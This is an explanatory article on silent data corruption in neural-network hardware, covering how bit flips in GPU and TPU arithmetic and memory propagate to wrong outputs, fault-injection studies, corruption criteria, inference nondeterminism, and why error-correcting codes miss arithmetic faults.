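# Silent data corruption in neural networks: how one undetected bit flip produces a wrong answer, and why it matters for reliability

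## How a neural network runs on a chip

Silent data corruption occurs when a computer produces a wrong result without signaling an error. In a neural network, the type of program behind image recognition and chatbots, a single bit flip can cause it. A bit flip is an unintended change of a binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Many flips are harmless. Understanding how a harmful one leads to a wrong answer requires some knowledge of what a network computes, where the chip stores the numbers and how it encodes them.

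### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a list of possible labels with a confidence score for each. It does this in layers. Each layer combines the list of numbers it receives with its own numbers, called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Developers set the weights by training the network, which then reuses them for every input. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations, and the network computes them again for each input.

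The combining is mostly multiplication and addition. If a layer receives activations $a_1, a_2, \dots$, its output number $c$ is

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_r a_r\, w_{r,c}$$

where $w_{r,c}$ is the weight that links input $r$ to output $c$, and $b_c$, the bias, is one more learned number. With activations 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, the result is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. A real layer may compute thousands of such sums from the same activations, each with its own column of weights, and the whole operation is a matrix multiplication. Fully connected layers, which link every input to every output, have exactly this form. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, slide a small block of weights across the picture, but a chip can rearrange that work into a matrix multiplication too. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also spend most of their arithmetic on matrix products.

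The network also performs steps between the multiplications that take less computation. ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero, so the −1 above becomes 0. If a bit flip had turned that −1 into −400, ReLU would still have output 0, and the error would not have reached the next layer. Pooling keeps the largest activation in a small area and discards the rest. Normalization rescales each activation using others, which keeps the values in a moderate range.

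In training, the computer runs an example forward through the layers (a forward pass), measures how far the output is from the desired one, works backward to find how each weight should change, and adjusts the weights. It repeats this over many examples. Inference uses the finished network and runs only forward passes, with constant weights. A language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) per forward pass, so a paragraph of text takes a long series of passes.

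### Where the numbers sit during a run

Large networks run on accelerators, chips with thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most familiar kind, and Google builds its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Both keep numbers in several kinds of storage, because faster memories hold less.

The weights are stored in main memory, which on these chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of a model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each. The weights take up 400 billion bytes, or 12.5 billion on each of 32 chips. Every weight must move from HBM to the arithmetic units at each generation step, which takes at least about 10 milliseconds. A flipped bit in a stored weight therefore enters the calculation for every later token until something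 overwrites it.

On the way to the arithmetic units, numbers pass through small buffers on the chip. MLC's *GPU Execution Model*, a programming guide, describes this route on Nvidia's recent Blackwell design. The GPU first copies a tile (a small block) of each matrix from main memory into shared memory, a buffer of at most 228 kilobytes in each of the chip's processor blocks. Matrix units called Tensor Cores then multiply the tiles and add up the products in another on-chip store, tensor memory. Older designs usually kept the running sums in registers, which are small, fast slots for values in immediate use. Finally, the GPU moves the sums into registers, converts them to the output format and writes them back to main memory. General-purpose cores handle steps such as ReLU and normalization. According to *Scaling on GPUs*, a set of Princeton course slides, these cores perform tens of trillions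 of operations per second, while the Tensor Cores perform hundreds of trillions.

A TPU multiplies in a systolic array, a grid of cells that each contain a multiplier and an adder. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a small accelerator of this type. The chip loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. Activations enter from the left and move across the grid. Each cell multiplies the passing activation by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum from the cell above, and sends the new sum down. If the matrix is larger than the grid, an accumulator register under each column collects the partial results over several rounds. Google's arrays typically measure 128 by 128 cells, so each array can perform 16,384 multiplications at once.

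How far the effect of a flipped bit spreads depends on where on the chip it happens. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the datapath, meaning the storage cells inside the arithmetic units, from the buffers. The chip reads a datapath value once, but it may read a buffered value many times because buffers hold data for reuse. One flip in a buffer can therefore affect many sums within a short time.

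### How the chip encodes a number

The same 16 bits can stand for quite different numbers depending on the format. A floating-point number resembles scientific notation in base two: a sign bit, exponent bits that set the scale, and mantissa bits that supply the precise digits. If the exponent bits read as the whole number $e$ and the $M$ mantissa bits as the whole number $m$, the value is

$$x = (-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-B} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^{M}}\right)$$

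where $s$ is the sign bit and $B$ is a fixed offset, 127 for formats with eight exponent bits and 15 for those with five. Take the bfloat16 pattern 0 10000000 1001001. Here $e$ is 128 and $m$ is 73, so the value is 2 × (1 + 73/128) = 3.140625, which is as close to π as bfloat16 gets. Two exponent patterns are exceptions to the formula. All zeros encodes zero and some extremely small numbers. All ones encodes infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero.

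| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit float (half precision) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| signed 8-bit integer | 1 | 0 | none (7 value bits) | 127 |

Bfloat16, which Google devised for its TPUs, is the 32-bit float with the last 16 mantissa bits removed. It keeps the wide range of the 32-bit float but has only two to three decimal digits of precision. The half-precision format is more precise than bfloat16 but has a far smaller range.

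An 8-bit integer has no exponent. It stores a whole number from −128 to 127, and multiplying that number by a scale factor shared by many values gives the value the network uses. With a scale factor of 1/64, for example, a stored 96 represents 1.5. Developers often convert trained networks to such a format, a step called quantization, to save memory and energy.

A single calculation usually mixes number formats. In a presentation of Google's TPU designs, Norrie and Patil (2020) list bfloat16 for the multiplications and 32-bit floats for the sums. The accelerator that Jonckers and colleagues studied takes in 8-bit integers, but the product of two of them can reach 16,384, so it keeps its sums as 32-bit integers. It then shifts each sum to the right, which drops the lowest bits, rounds it, and clips any value outside the 8-bit range. A bit flip in a running sum therefore affects a much wider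 number than a flip in a weight does, though the shift or the clipping may remove part of the error. Newer chips also support narrower formats. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA’s Blackwell Architecture* (2025) describes how Blackwell also computes in 4-bit and 6-bit floats.

### From a fault to a wrong output

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues standardized in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. In hardware, a fault is a physical problem, such as a defective transistor. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is a departure from correct service, such as a wrong result that reaches the user. A fault is dormant while it produces no error, and many errors never become failures.

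*Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) illustrates this with an AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Suppose a fault forces the output to 0. If either input is 0, the output is still correct and the fault stays dormant. If both inputs are 1, the gate outputs 0 instead of 1, which is an error. The error becomes a failure only if the wrong bit changes the system's decision.

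If a gate inside a multiplier outputs a wrong bit, the product is wrong. That product goes into a sum, which becomes an activation that the next layer multiplies by many weights. Eventually the output scores shift, and if they shift far enough, a different label gets the highest score. But an error at any step may have no effect on the next, for example when rounding removes the difference or when the scores change slightly but their order doesn't. *PHOENIX* (2026), which is about keeping language-model training running through hardware trouble, lists three possible outcomes of an error: a correct output, silent data corruption, or a visible failure such as a crash or an unresponsive system.

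Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault happens once and leaves the circuit intact, as when a particle strike flips a stored bit. A permanent fault is always present. *ITHICA* (2026), which proposes a way to catch such faults in processors, lists manufacturing defects, wear and design bugs as examples. An intermittent fault comes and goes as temperature, voltage or workload changes, and is often an early sign of a permanent one.

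The distinction between permanent and intermittent faults is not sharp. A defect may always be present in the silicon but show only when particular data pass through the broken path, as with the AND gate. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of defective GPUs in language-model training, models this with a rate $r$, the chance that the defect corrupts something at any one eligible step. The chance of at least one corruption over $n$ such steps is then $1-(1-r)^n$. If $r$ is one in a thousand, a hundred-step test would miss the defect about 90 percent of the time, while a thousand-step run would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one corruption. Industry usage also varies. Meta (2025) classes load-dependent faults in its own data centres as "transient errors", although they are intermittent by the definitions above.

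### Fault injection and the fault-free run

Waiting for natural faults would take too long, and nobody would know exactly which bit had flipped. Most researchers therefore cause faults themselves, a method called fault injection. Jonckers and colleagues first run the network on an image without a fault and save the output. They then rerun it on the same image many times, each time flipping one bit in a random register at a random moment, and compare each output with the saved one. If the two outputs differ, the flip caused the difference, provided that two fault-free runs would give the same output. A language model that picks its words partly at random meets that condition only if the experimenters also fix the random choices.

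This comparison uses the fault-free run as its reference, and that run's output may itself be wrong. One of the networks that Jonckers and colleagues tested labels only 70.8 percent of its images correctly on fault-free hardware. If a bit flip changes one of its wrong labels to the right one, the experiment still records a corruption. The result measures how much hardware faults change the network's behaviour, which is separate from the network's accuracy.

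Experimenters can inject at several depths. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, compare the options for GPUs:

- At the algorithm level, software alters a weight or an activation directly. This is fast, but it ignores how the GPU carries out the calculation.
- At the instruction level, a tool flips a bit in a register that a GPU instruction is about to use, while the program runs on a real chip.
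- At the microarchitecture level, a simulator imitates the chip's internal components and the fault strikes one of those. This follows the hardware most closely, but it can run orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU, and manufacturers rarely publish enough detail to simulate their latest designs.

Chai and colleagues chose the instruction level and tested six language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Jonckers and colleagues worked in more detail than any of these options, simulating their accelerator's circuit description one clock cycle at a time. They used tiny image classifiers, partly to keep simulation time manageable. Aiming a particle beam at a real chip comes closer to natural conditions than any simulation, but experimenters can observe few of the signals inside the chip, so they learn little about how a flip affects the output.

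Every injection study leaves some faults out. Li and colleagues, working at the algorithm level, excluded main memory and the control logic that directs the arithmetic units. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites Ahmadilivani and colleagues' review of 139 papers, which found that the field has concentrated on silent corruption and neglected hangs and crashes. According to the review, software-level injection also cannot reveal certain failures in the flow of execution. A study confined to weights and activations may therefore represent wrong answers fairly well but give a poor estimate of how often the program hangs or crashes.

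Chai and colleagues made 500 runs for each bit position they tested, so a small difference between neighbouring bits is weak evidence that flipping one alters the output more often than flipping the other. If the true share of altered outputs at one position were 10 percent, the measured share would fall within 2.6 percentage points of that in 95 percent of such experiments.

Finally, injection shows how often a fault does damage once it has occurred, and says nothing about how often faults occur. To get from one to the other, Li and colleagues add up the contributions of the chip's components:

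$$\text{FIT} = \sum_{\text{component}} R_{\text{raw}} \times S_{\text{component}} \times \text{SDC}_{\text{component}}$$

FIT, or failures in time, is the expected number of failures per billion hours of operation. $R_{\text{raw}}$ is the rate of raw faults per megabit of storage, $S$ is the component's size, and the last factor is its SDC probability, which is the share of faults that end in silent corruption among those that reach live program data. Fault injection estimates only this probability. Li and colleagues used a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, which they extrapolated from measurements on an older generation of chips. Any error in that figure changes every failure rate they calculate by the same proportion.

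## Silent corruption compared with crashes, hangs and harmless faults

A fault that reaches a running program can end in several ways, and only some of them give the operator a warning. The Open Compute Project, a group through which Meta, Google, Nvidia and other companies cooperate on data-centre hardware, sorted the outcomes into four categories in its 2025 white paper *Silent Data Corruption in AI*. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, restate them:

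- A benign fault leaves the program's output unaffected. Engineers also call this a masked fault.
- A corrected error is one that a protection mechanism detects and repairs. The usual mechanism is an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits in memory that reveal and undo a small number of flips.
- A detected unrecoverable error sets off a detector, but the hardware cannot restore the right output.
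- Silent data corruption is a wrong output that no detector has flagged.

A program can also crash, stopping before it finishes, or hang, running far beyond its normal time without delivering anything.

Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU gate by gate, fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, and had the GPU run a small test program. They had more than 50,000 harmful runs to sort, so they needed rules that could be applied automatically. If a run took more than twice as long as the fault-free run, they recorded a hang. If the hardware raised a machine check exception, its report of an error it cannot repair, they recorded a detected unrecoverable error. Otherwise, they compared the contents of memory with those from the fault-free run and recorded a masked fault if they were identical or silent corruption if they differed.

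These tests don't separate corrected errors from masked faults, since both leave the right output. To tell them apart, an operator needs the hardware's count of corrected errors. The factor of two is a convention, so a run that takes 1.9 times as long and gets the right answer counts as masked, although in a moving car the answer might come too late.

A wrong result counts as silent corruption only if nothing in the system signals the error, so the same bit flip can be silent on one system and detected on another. Adding a check that catches the wrong value before the program delivers it turns silent corruption into a detected error. Dimitris Gizopoulos, writing on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, therefore objects to phrases such as "SDC detection", because silent data corruption is by definition an end result that nobody detected or corrected. Engineers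 can instead detect the defect or the error it causes. He wants every result a computer produces to be either correct or known to be incorrect. "SDC detection" is still a common phrase, and *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it in its subtitle.

### One picture, six outcomes

Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose network should recognize an oncoming truck so that the car brakes in time. After a bit flip, the network labels the truck a bird, and the car may not brake. The table applies this example to each outcome and gives a typical cause.

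| Outcome | What happens to the picture | What the operator sees | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | A flip makes a negative activation more negative. ReLU sets it to zero anyway, and the answer is "truck". | Nothing | Nothing, and there is no need to |
| Corrected | ECC repairs a flipped bit in a weight before the chip uses it. The answer is "truck". | One more repair in the error log | Replace the memory if the count keeps rising |
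| Detected unrecoverable error | Two bits flip in the same word of memory. ECC notices the damage but cannot undo it. | A hardware error report | Reload the weights and retry the picture |
| Crash | A flip changes a memory address, and the operating system stops the program. | An error message and no answer | Restart the program and retry |
| Hang | A flip changes a loop counter, and the program never finishes. | No answer until a timer runs out | Stop the program, restart it and retry |
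| Silent data corruption | A flip makes an activation far too large. The answer is "bird". | A normal answer | Nothing, because there is no sign of trouble |

In a data centre, a retry takes little time if the program only classifies pictures, but a failure in a long computation can lose more work. *PHOENIX*, a system that keeps language-model training running through hardware trouble, was built for clusters where one double-bit memory error can end a whole training job. The user then has to queue again for the machine and resume from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. *PHOENIX* detects unresponsive machines using time limits on communication and heartbeats, which are regular messages confirming that a machine is still working.

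Crashes and hangs are also dangerous in the car, because a restart may take longer than the truck takes to arrive. But a missing answer can trigger a fallback, such as braking as a precaution, while the wrong answer "bird" would not.

Corruption is "silent" when no part of the hardware or software raises an alarm, even if a person notices the error. If a vehicle's neural network classifies a truck as a bird because of an undetected bit flip, the corruption is still silent even though a passenger can see the truck through the window. Operators often learn of a problem from someone who notices strange results. According to Meta, engineers then have to collect measurements at every stage of the processing, and the affected cluster stays out of use until they find the faulty machine.

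### When a network's output counts as wrong

Tung and colleagues counted any difference in memory as corruption. That suits a test program that multiplies matrices, where every bit of the result matters. Li and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading for a neural network, whose output is a ranked list of labels with confidence scores. A flip may change the score for the label "truck" from 0.8000 to 0.7999 without any consequence. In AlexNet, one of the image networks they tested, a bit-by-bit comparison would have counted every fault that altered a value in the last layer, but only about 5.5 percent of those faults also changed the ranking.

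They therefore proposed four criteria, each of which compares the faulty run with the fault-free run on the same picture:

- **SDC-1**: the top-ranked label differs from the fault-free one.
- **SDC-5**: the top-ranked label is not among the five highest labels of the fault-free run.
- **SDC-10%**: the confidence score of the top-ranked label differs by more than 10 percent from the fault-free run.
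- **SDC-20%**: the same, with a limit of 20 percent.

Suppose the fault-free run gives "truck" a score of 0.80 and "bus" 0.10, while "bird" is far down the list. If the percentages are relative to the fault-free top score, four possible faulty runs count as follows:

| Top answer after the fault | SDC-1 | SDC-5 | SDC-10% | SDC-20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck, 0.77 | no | no | no | no |
| truck, 0.70 | no | no | yes | no |
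| bus, 0.50 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| bird, 0.99 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every SDC-5 case is also an SDC-1 case, but the label criteria are independent of the score criteria. If "truck" leads "bus" by 0.41 to 0.40, a tiny error can reverse their order while barely changing the top score, which counts as corruption under SDC-1 but not under SDC-10%.

Three of the four networks that Li and colleagues tested choose among 1,000 labels, and for these the criteria gave nearly the same results, because when a fault displaced the top label, the replacement usually came from outside the original top five and had a very different score. The fourth network, ConvNet, has only ten labels, so a wrong label often falls within the top five and the SDC-5 count is low. The percentage criteria don't apply to NiN, one of the 1,000-label networks, because it outputs a ranking without confidence scores.

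Because the criteria differed so little for three of the four networks, Li and colleagues used only SDC-1 for the rest of their study. They consider it the most critical of the four criteria, since software acting on a network's output typically uses the top label. SDC-1 is a sensible default, but it ignores what the labels mean. Misclassifying a truck as a bus counts as SDC-1 just as misclassifying it as a bird does, even though a car should brake for a bus too. A safety engineer would want to compare the car's actions with and without the fault, which requires a model of everything that happens after the classification.

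### SDC probability

The SDC probability in Li and colleagues' formula for the failure rate is a conditional probability:

$$P_{\text{SDC}} = \Pr(\text{silent corruption} \mid \text{a fault has affected visible program state})$$

Visible program state is the data that a program's instructions can read, such as the contents of registers and memory. If researchers inject 3,000 faults into this state, one per run, and 30 runs end with a different top label, they estimate that 1 percent of such faults change the label. This figure applies only to runs in which a fault has occurred. Nearly all runs have none, so hardware errors cause the network to mislabel far fewer than one picture in a hundred.

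At the raw fault rate that Li and colleagues assume, one megabit of unprotected storage with an SDC probability of 1 percent would cause about 0.2 silent corruptions per billion hours. Ten thousand chips, each with one such megabit, would together produce about one silent corruption every 56 years. Real accelerators have far more storage and other sources of faults, so this is not an estimate for a data centre.

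The condition also makes results from different studies hard to compare, because researchers count different things as faults. Tung and colleagues first removed every location in the circuit where the test program could not have revealed a fault. For one program, this reduced the candidates from 6,925 to 1,507. If 300 of the remaining locations led to silent corruption, that would be about 20 percent of the reduced list but 4 percent of the full one.

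Permanent defects make the rate of silent corruption harder to estimate. A particle strike affects one run, so multiplying the rate of strikes by the SDC probability gives the rate of silent corruptions, but a defective multiplier is a single fault that may corrupt thousands of runs. Gizopoulos points out in the SIGARCH post that data-centre operators have reported that about one processor in a thousand has a defect capable of causing silent corruption, but nobody knows how many wrong results those processors produce per day. The number depends on how often their programs use the defective part and whether the defect is active at the time. He doubts that anyone can measure the rate directly, because the events leave no trace to count.

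### Hard cases

**The confidence changes but the answer doesn't.** If the truck's score falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the fault counts as masked under SDC-1 but as corruption under SDC-10%. Which classification is right depends on how the score is used. If the car brakes only for objects recognized with a confidence of at least 0.75, the lower score prevents it from braking even though the label is still correct.

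A fault can change a language model's token probabilities without changing which token is most probable. Whether this affects the text depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, while at higher temperatures it picks at random according to the probabilities. If a fault lowers the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.8, a model that samples this way will pick some other token twice as often, but a test at temperature zero will show no change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of variation between healthy runs, therefore compares token probabilities as well as the finished text, and notes that shifts in them may affect performance when the temperature is above zero.

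A fault can turn a wrong answer into the right one. This still counts as corruption when the output is compared with the fault-free run, and it should, because the same defect may cause the next image to be misclassified. Measuring only the change in accuracy would hide the problem. If a defect corrects ten answers in a thousand and makes ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed.

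Answers can also change without a hardware fault. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined servers that save time by reusing earlier calculations when requests begin with the same text. On school-level arithmetic problems, reuse changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

A bit flip that produces NaN, the "not a number" value, becomes a detected error only if some piece of software tests for NaN and stops. Without that test, the flip can cause silent corruption. In a fully connected layer, a single NaN activation turns every output into NaN. Most programming languages treat any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN as false, so a routine that searches the scores for the largest may return the first label on its list. In the usual ordering of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, that label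 is "tench", a fish, and the program may output it with no sign of an error.

Testing for NaN takes little compute and is worthwhile, but it would catch few corrupted values. Only 1.01 percent of the corrupted values that Tung and colleagues recorded were NaN or infinity. Nearly all the others were ordinary but incorrect numbers.

**The text has different words but is still correct.** In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large language model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City.

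No hardware fault was involved, but if a bit flip had caused the switch, an exact comparison of the two texts would count it as silent corruption, while a reader who checks facts would call it masked. The reader's standard seems better for an encyclopedia-style answer. An exact comparison is safer for program code or a command to another program, where a single changed token can matter. A result for a language model therefore means little unless the researchers state which standard they applied. Even a harmless change of wording can change what the model writes next, so the texts may diverge further as they go on.

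**Healthy servers can give different answers to the same prompt.** The 1,000 answers in the Feynman experiment included 80 distinct texts because computers round after every addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the chip splits up its sums, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

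Reusing earlier calculations has a similar effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* ran eighty multi-step tasks on a model with seven billion weights, processing one request at a time. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token and reported probability. With reuse on, 37.4 percent of the tasks diverged with 16-bit weights and 82.5 percent with 4-bit weights.

None of this is silent data corruption, because the hardware ran the program correctly and each result follows from a legitimate order of operations. But it makes corruption harder to test for, since there is no longer a single fault-free output to compare with. A researcher can restore a single reference output by keeping the batch size and the state of the server's stored calculations constant, but an operator who only compares the texts from two busy servers will get many false alarms.

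The size of a disturbance can help distinguish silent corruption from harmless numerical variation. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small language model on the same text, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The highest-scoring token changed in 62 of 32,640 decisions, or 0.19 percent. If decisions were independent, a 300-token answer would have about a 43 percent chance of at least one change at that rate. All 62 changes occurred where the raw scores of the two leading tokens were less than 0.05 apart, and batching never shifted the gap between the two scores by more than 0.086.

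If a token that was far ahead suddenly loses, rounding is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a hardware fault or software bug becomes a serious possibility. But a fault that shifts a score by only 0.03 would look the same as normal variation. The limit also has to be measured separately for each setup. For example, the shifts were eight times as large in bfloat16 as in half precision, because bfloat16 has three fewer mantissa bits.

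**A software bug produces the wrong output.** In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three bugs. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. The second, a faulty configuration on Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third was in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. It caused a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens to sometimes drop the most probable one.

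To a user, this looks exactly like silent data corruption, because the answers were wrong or worse than they should have been and no error message appeared. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. But the Open Compute Project's categories cover only the outcomes of hardware faults, so they exclude these incidents, in which the chips correctly executed faulty instructions.

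In principle, rerunning a program on a healthy chip distinguishes a software bug from a hardware fault, because only the bug will recur. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses this idea to find defective GPUs in its training clusters. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replays the exact workload and data that triggered a failure, since defective GPUs often pass general stress tests. The system had handled 40 incidents by the time of publication.

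A replay doesn't always show whether hardware or software caused an error. The compiler bug at Anthropic appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same request could work once and fail the next time, as it might with an intermittent hardware fault. Meta warns that engineers cannot always reproduce silent corruption, because it depends on data, temperature and electrical conditions. A GPU that passes the replay may therefore still be defective.

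## What flips bits in AI hardware and why protection misses them

A stray particle can flip a bit in a healthy chip. Flips can also come from within the chip, through a flaw that the factory's tests missed, wear from months of heavy use, or a circuit slightly too slow for its voltage or temperature. Chip makers protect memory well against flipped bits but give much less protection to the circuits that do the calculating, where most of the silent corruption that operators have traced to a component began.

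### Particle strikes

Cosmic rays hit the atmosphere and produce neutrons, some of which reach the ground. A neutron that disturbs a transistor can flip a stored bit or send a brief pulse through a logic circuit. The pulse matters only if a register stores the circuit's output at that moment.

The risk rises with altitude. The flow of neutrons is about 3.5 times as high at 1.5 kilometres as at sea level, and about 300 times as high at airliner cruising height. The Cassini space probe, launched in 1997, carried two recorders with 2.5 gigabits of memory each, and its error-correcting circuits detected about 280 flipped bits a day. On one day in November 1997, during a burst of particles from the Sun, the count more than quadrupled.

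On the ground, researchers need a particle accelerator to see enough events. For *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues ran image networks on two older Nvidia GPUs in neutron beams. About 13 neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour at sea level, whereas the beam delivered about 3.5 million per second. The tests were equivalent to more than 380,000 years of natural exposure. Even under the beam, fewer than one run in 1,000 ended in an error.

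### Defects, ageing and slow circuits

A manufacturer tests each chip with a set of input patterns. If a defect appears only with data outside that set, the chip passes and goes on sale. Operators then run their own stress test, called burn-in, before putting a machine to work.

At ByteDance, burn-in caught only a quarter of the confirmed cases of silent corruption, according to *SDCs in the Wild*. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, a further 10 percent within six months, and 40 percent after about a year. These shares are rough because the study analysed only 23 defective GPUs. The paper attributes the pattern to wear, and the GPU vendor's analysis points to resistance drift, in which repeated heavy computation puts electrical stress on the circuits and gradually changes their resistance. Once a GPU starts to make errors, it usually makes them more and more often.

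Hardware that produces its first error after months of use may be wearing out, or it may have had a flaw from the start that no earlier data exposed. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a study published by Amazon, lists both ageing and latent defects as reasons that machines that were healthy at first begin to corrupt data.

A circuit can also fail because a signal arrives too late. If a chip's clock ticks two billion times a second, a signal has 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to get from one register through the gates to the next. Suppose the slowest path takes 480 picoseconds. If the supply voltage dips and the gates slow down by 5 percent, the signal needs 504 picoseconds, and the register may store the old bit instead of the new one. Heat can also slow a circuit, and ageing uses up the margin the designers left. The same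 circuit may work correctly at a higher voltage or with a slower clock.

Whether the delay causes an error depends on the numbers being added. Adding 1 to the binary number 0110 changes only the last bit, but adding 1 to 0111 makes a carry travel through every position before the top bit becomes 1. If the clock ticks before the last carry arrives, a simple adder stores 0000 instead of 1000. Real chips use faster adders, but they also have slow paths that only some inputs use.

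Tung and colleagues cite work by Intel, Auburn University and the University of Athens that identifies narrow timing margins as the major source of silent corruption in central processing units (CPUs). The behavior of ByteDance's defective GPUs is consistent with this cause, though nobody has shown that timing was responsible. When Lei and colleagues rescaled the inputs of a matrix multiplication on one of these GPUs, errors appeared only in certain ranges of values. They also repeated the original multiplication about 920,000 times. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but in rare cases the GPU returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

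Defective GPUs produce errors at very different rates. In *SDCs in the Wild*, some reproduced the error every time they reran the workload that had raised the alarm, while the one that failed least often did so about once in 100 million reruns. The study also tested matrix multiplication in several number formats on four defective GPUs. All four failed with 32-bit floats, 64-bit floats or both, and none failed with half precision or bfloat16. A plausible explanation is that circuits for longer numbers contain more transistors that can break. But four GPUs are too few to establish a rule, and Lei and colleagues traced a different fault to a matrix unit that failed when it multiplied bfloat16 numbers.

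### How ECC corrects one flip and detects two

The simplest protection for stored data is a parity bit, an extra bit chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd, which shows that an error occurred but not which bit flipped. An error-correcting code adds several parity checks on overlapping groups of bits, so the combination of failed checks identifies the flipped bit.

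The method is easiest to follow with four data bits, say 1011. The memory numbers seven positions from 1 to 7, puts the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and uses positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits:

- Check bit 1 makes the number of 1s even in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check bit 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check bit 4 does the same for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The seven bits are 0110011. An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. The first seven already contain four 1s, so the eighth bit is 0.

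When the chip reads the word, it counts the 1s again:

| Flipped positions | Groups that fail | Total of all eight bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | even | passes on 1011 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | odd | flips position 6 back and passes on 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 4 | even | reports an unrecoverable error |
| 3, 5 and 6 | none | odd | passes on 0101 |

Each position belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to it. Position 6 is in groups 2 and 4, so when those two fail and the total is odd, the circuit flips position 6 back.

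With two flips, the numbers of the failed groups add up to 5, the position of a correct bit. Flipping that bit would create a third error. The circuit avoids this by checking the total number of 1s, which is even here but would be odd after a single flip. At least two bits must therefore be wrong, but the circuit can't locate them, so it can only report the error.

Three flips can defeat the code. In the last row, all three groups pass and only the total is odd, as it would be if the eighth bit alone had flipped. The circuit therefore accepts the data as correct and passes on 0101, causing silent corruption.

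Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. With $r$ check bits there are $2^r$ combinations of passed and failed checks. The code needs one combination for each of the $k$ data bits, one for each check bit and one for "no error", so

$$2^r \ge k + r + 1$$

For 64 data bits, $r$ must be at least 7. The overall parity bit brings the total to 8 extra bits, so the stored word has 72 bits. Designers also reduce the chance of several flips in the same word. They space a word's bits apart so that one particle strike on neighbouring cells damages different words. Some systems also periodically read the whole memory and repair single flips before a second can occur in the same word.

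### Why ECC misses errors in arithmetic and control

Suppose a GPU multiplies 3 by 5, and a defect in the multiplier forces the lowest bit of the result to 0. The memory delivers both inputs intact, and their ECC checks pass. The multiplier outputs 14 (1110) instead of 15 (1111). When the GPU stores the result, the memory computes check bits from 1110, so every later read passes too. ECC checks only whether a stored value has changed since it was written, so it cannot detect that the multiplier produced the wrong value.

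A fault in the control logic has the same effect. If the GPU skips a calculation, or writes a correct number to the wrong address, each word in memory still matches its check bits. Catching such errors directly requires repeating the calculation. Tung and colleagues note that full duplication doubles the amount of computation, and that correcting an error by majority vote triples it.

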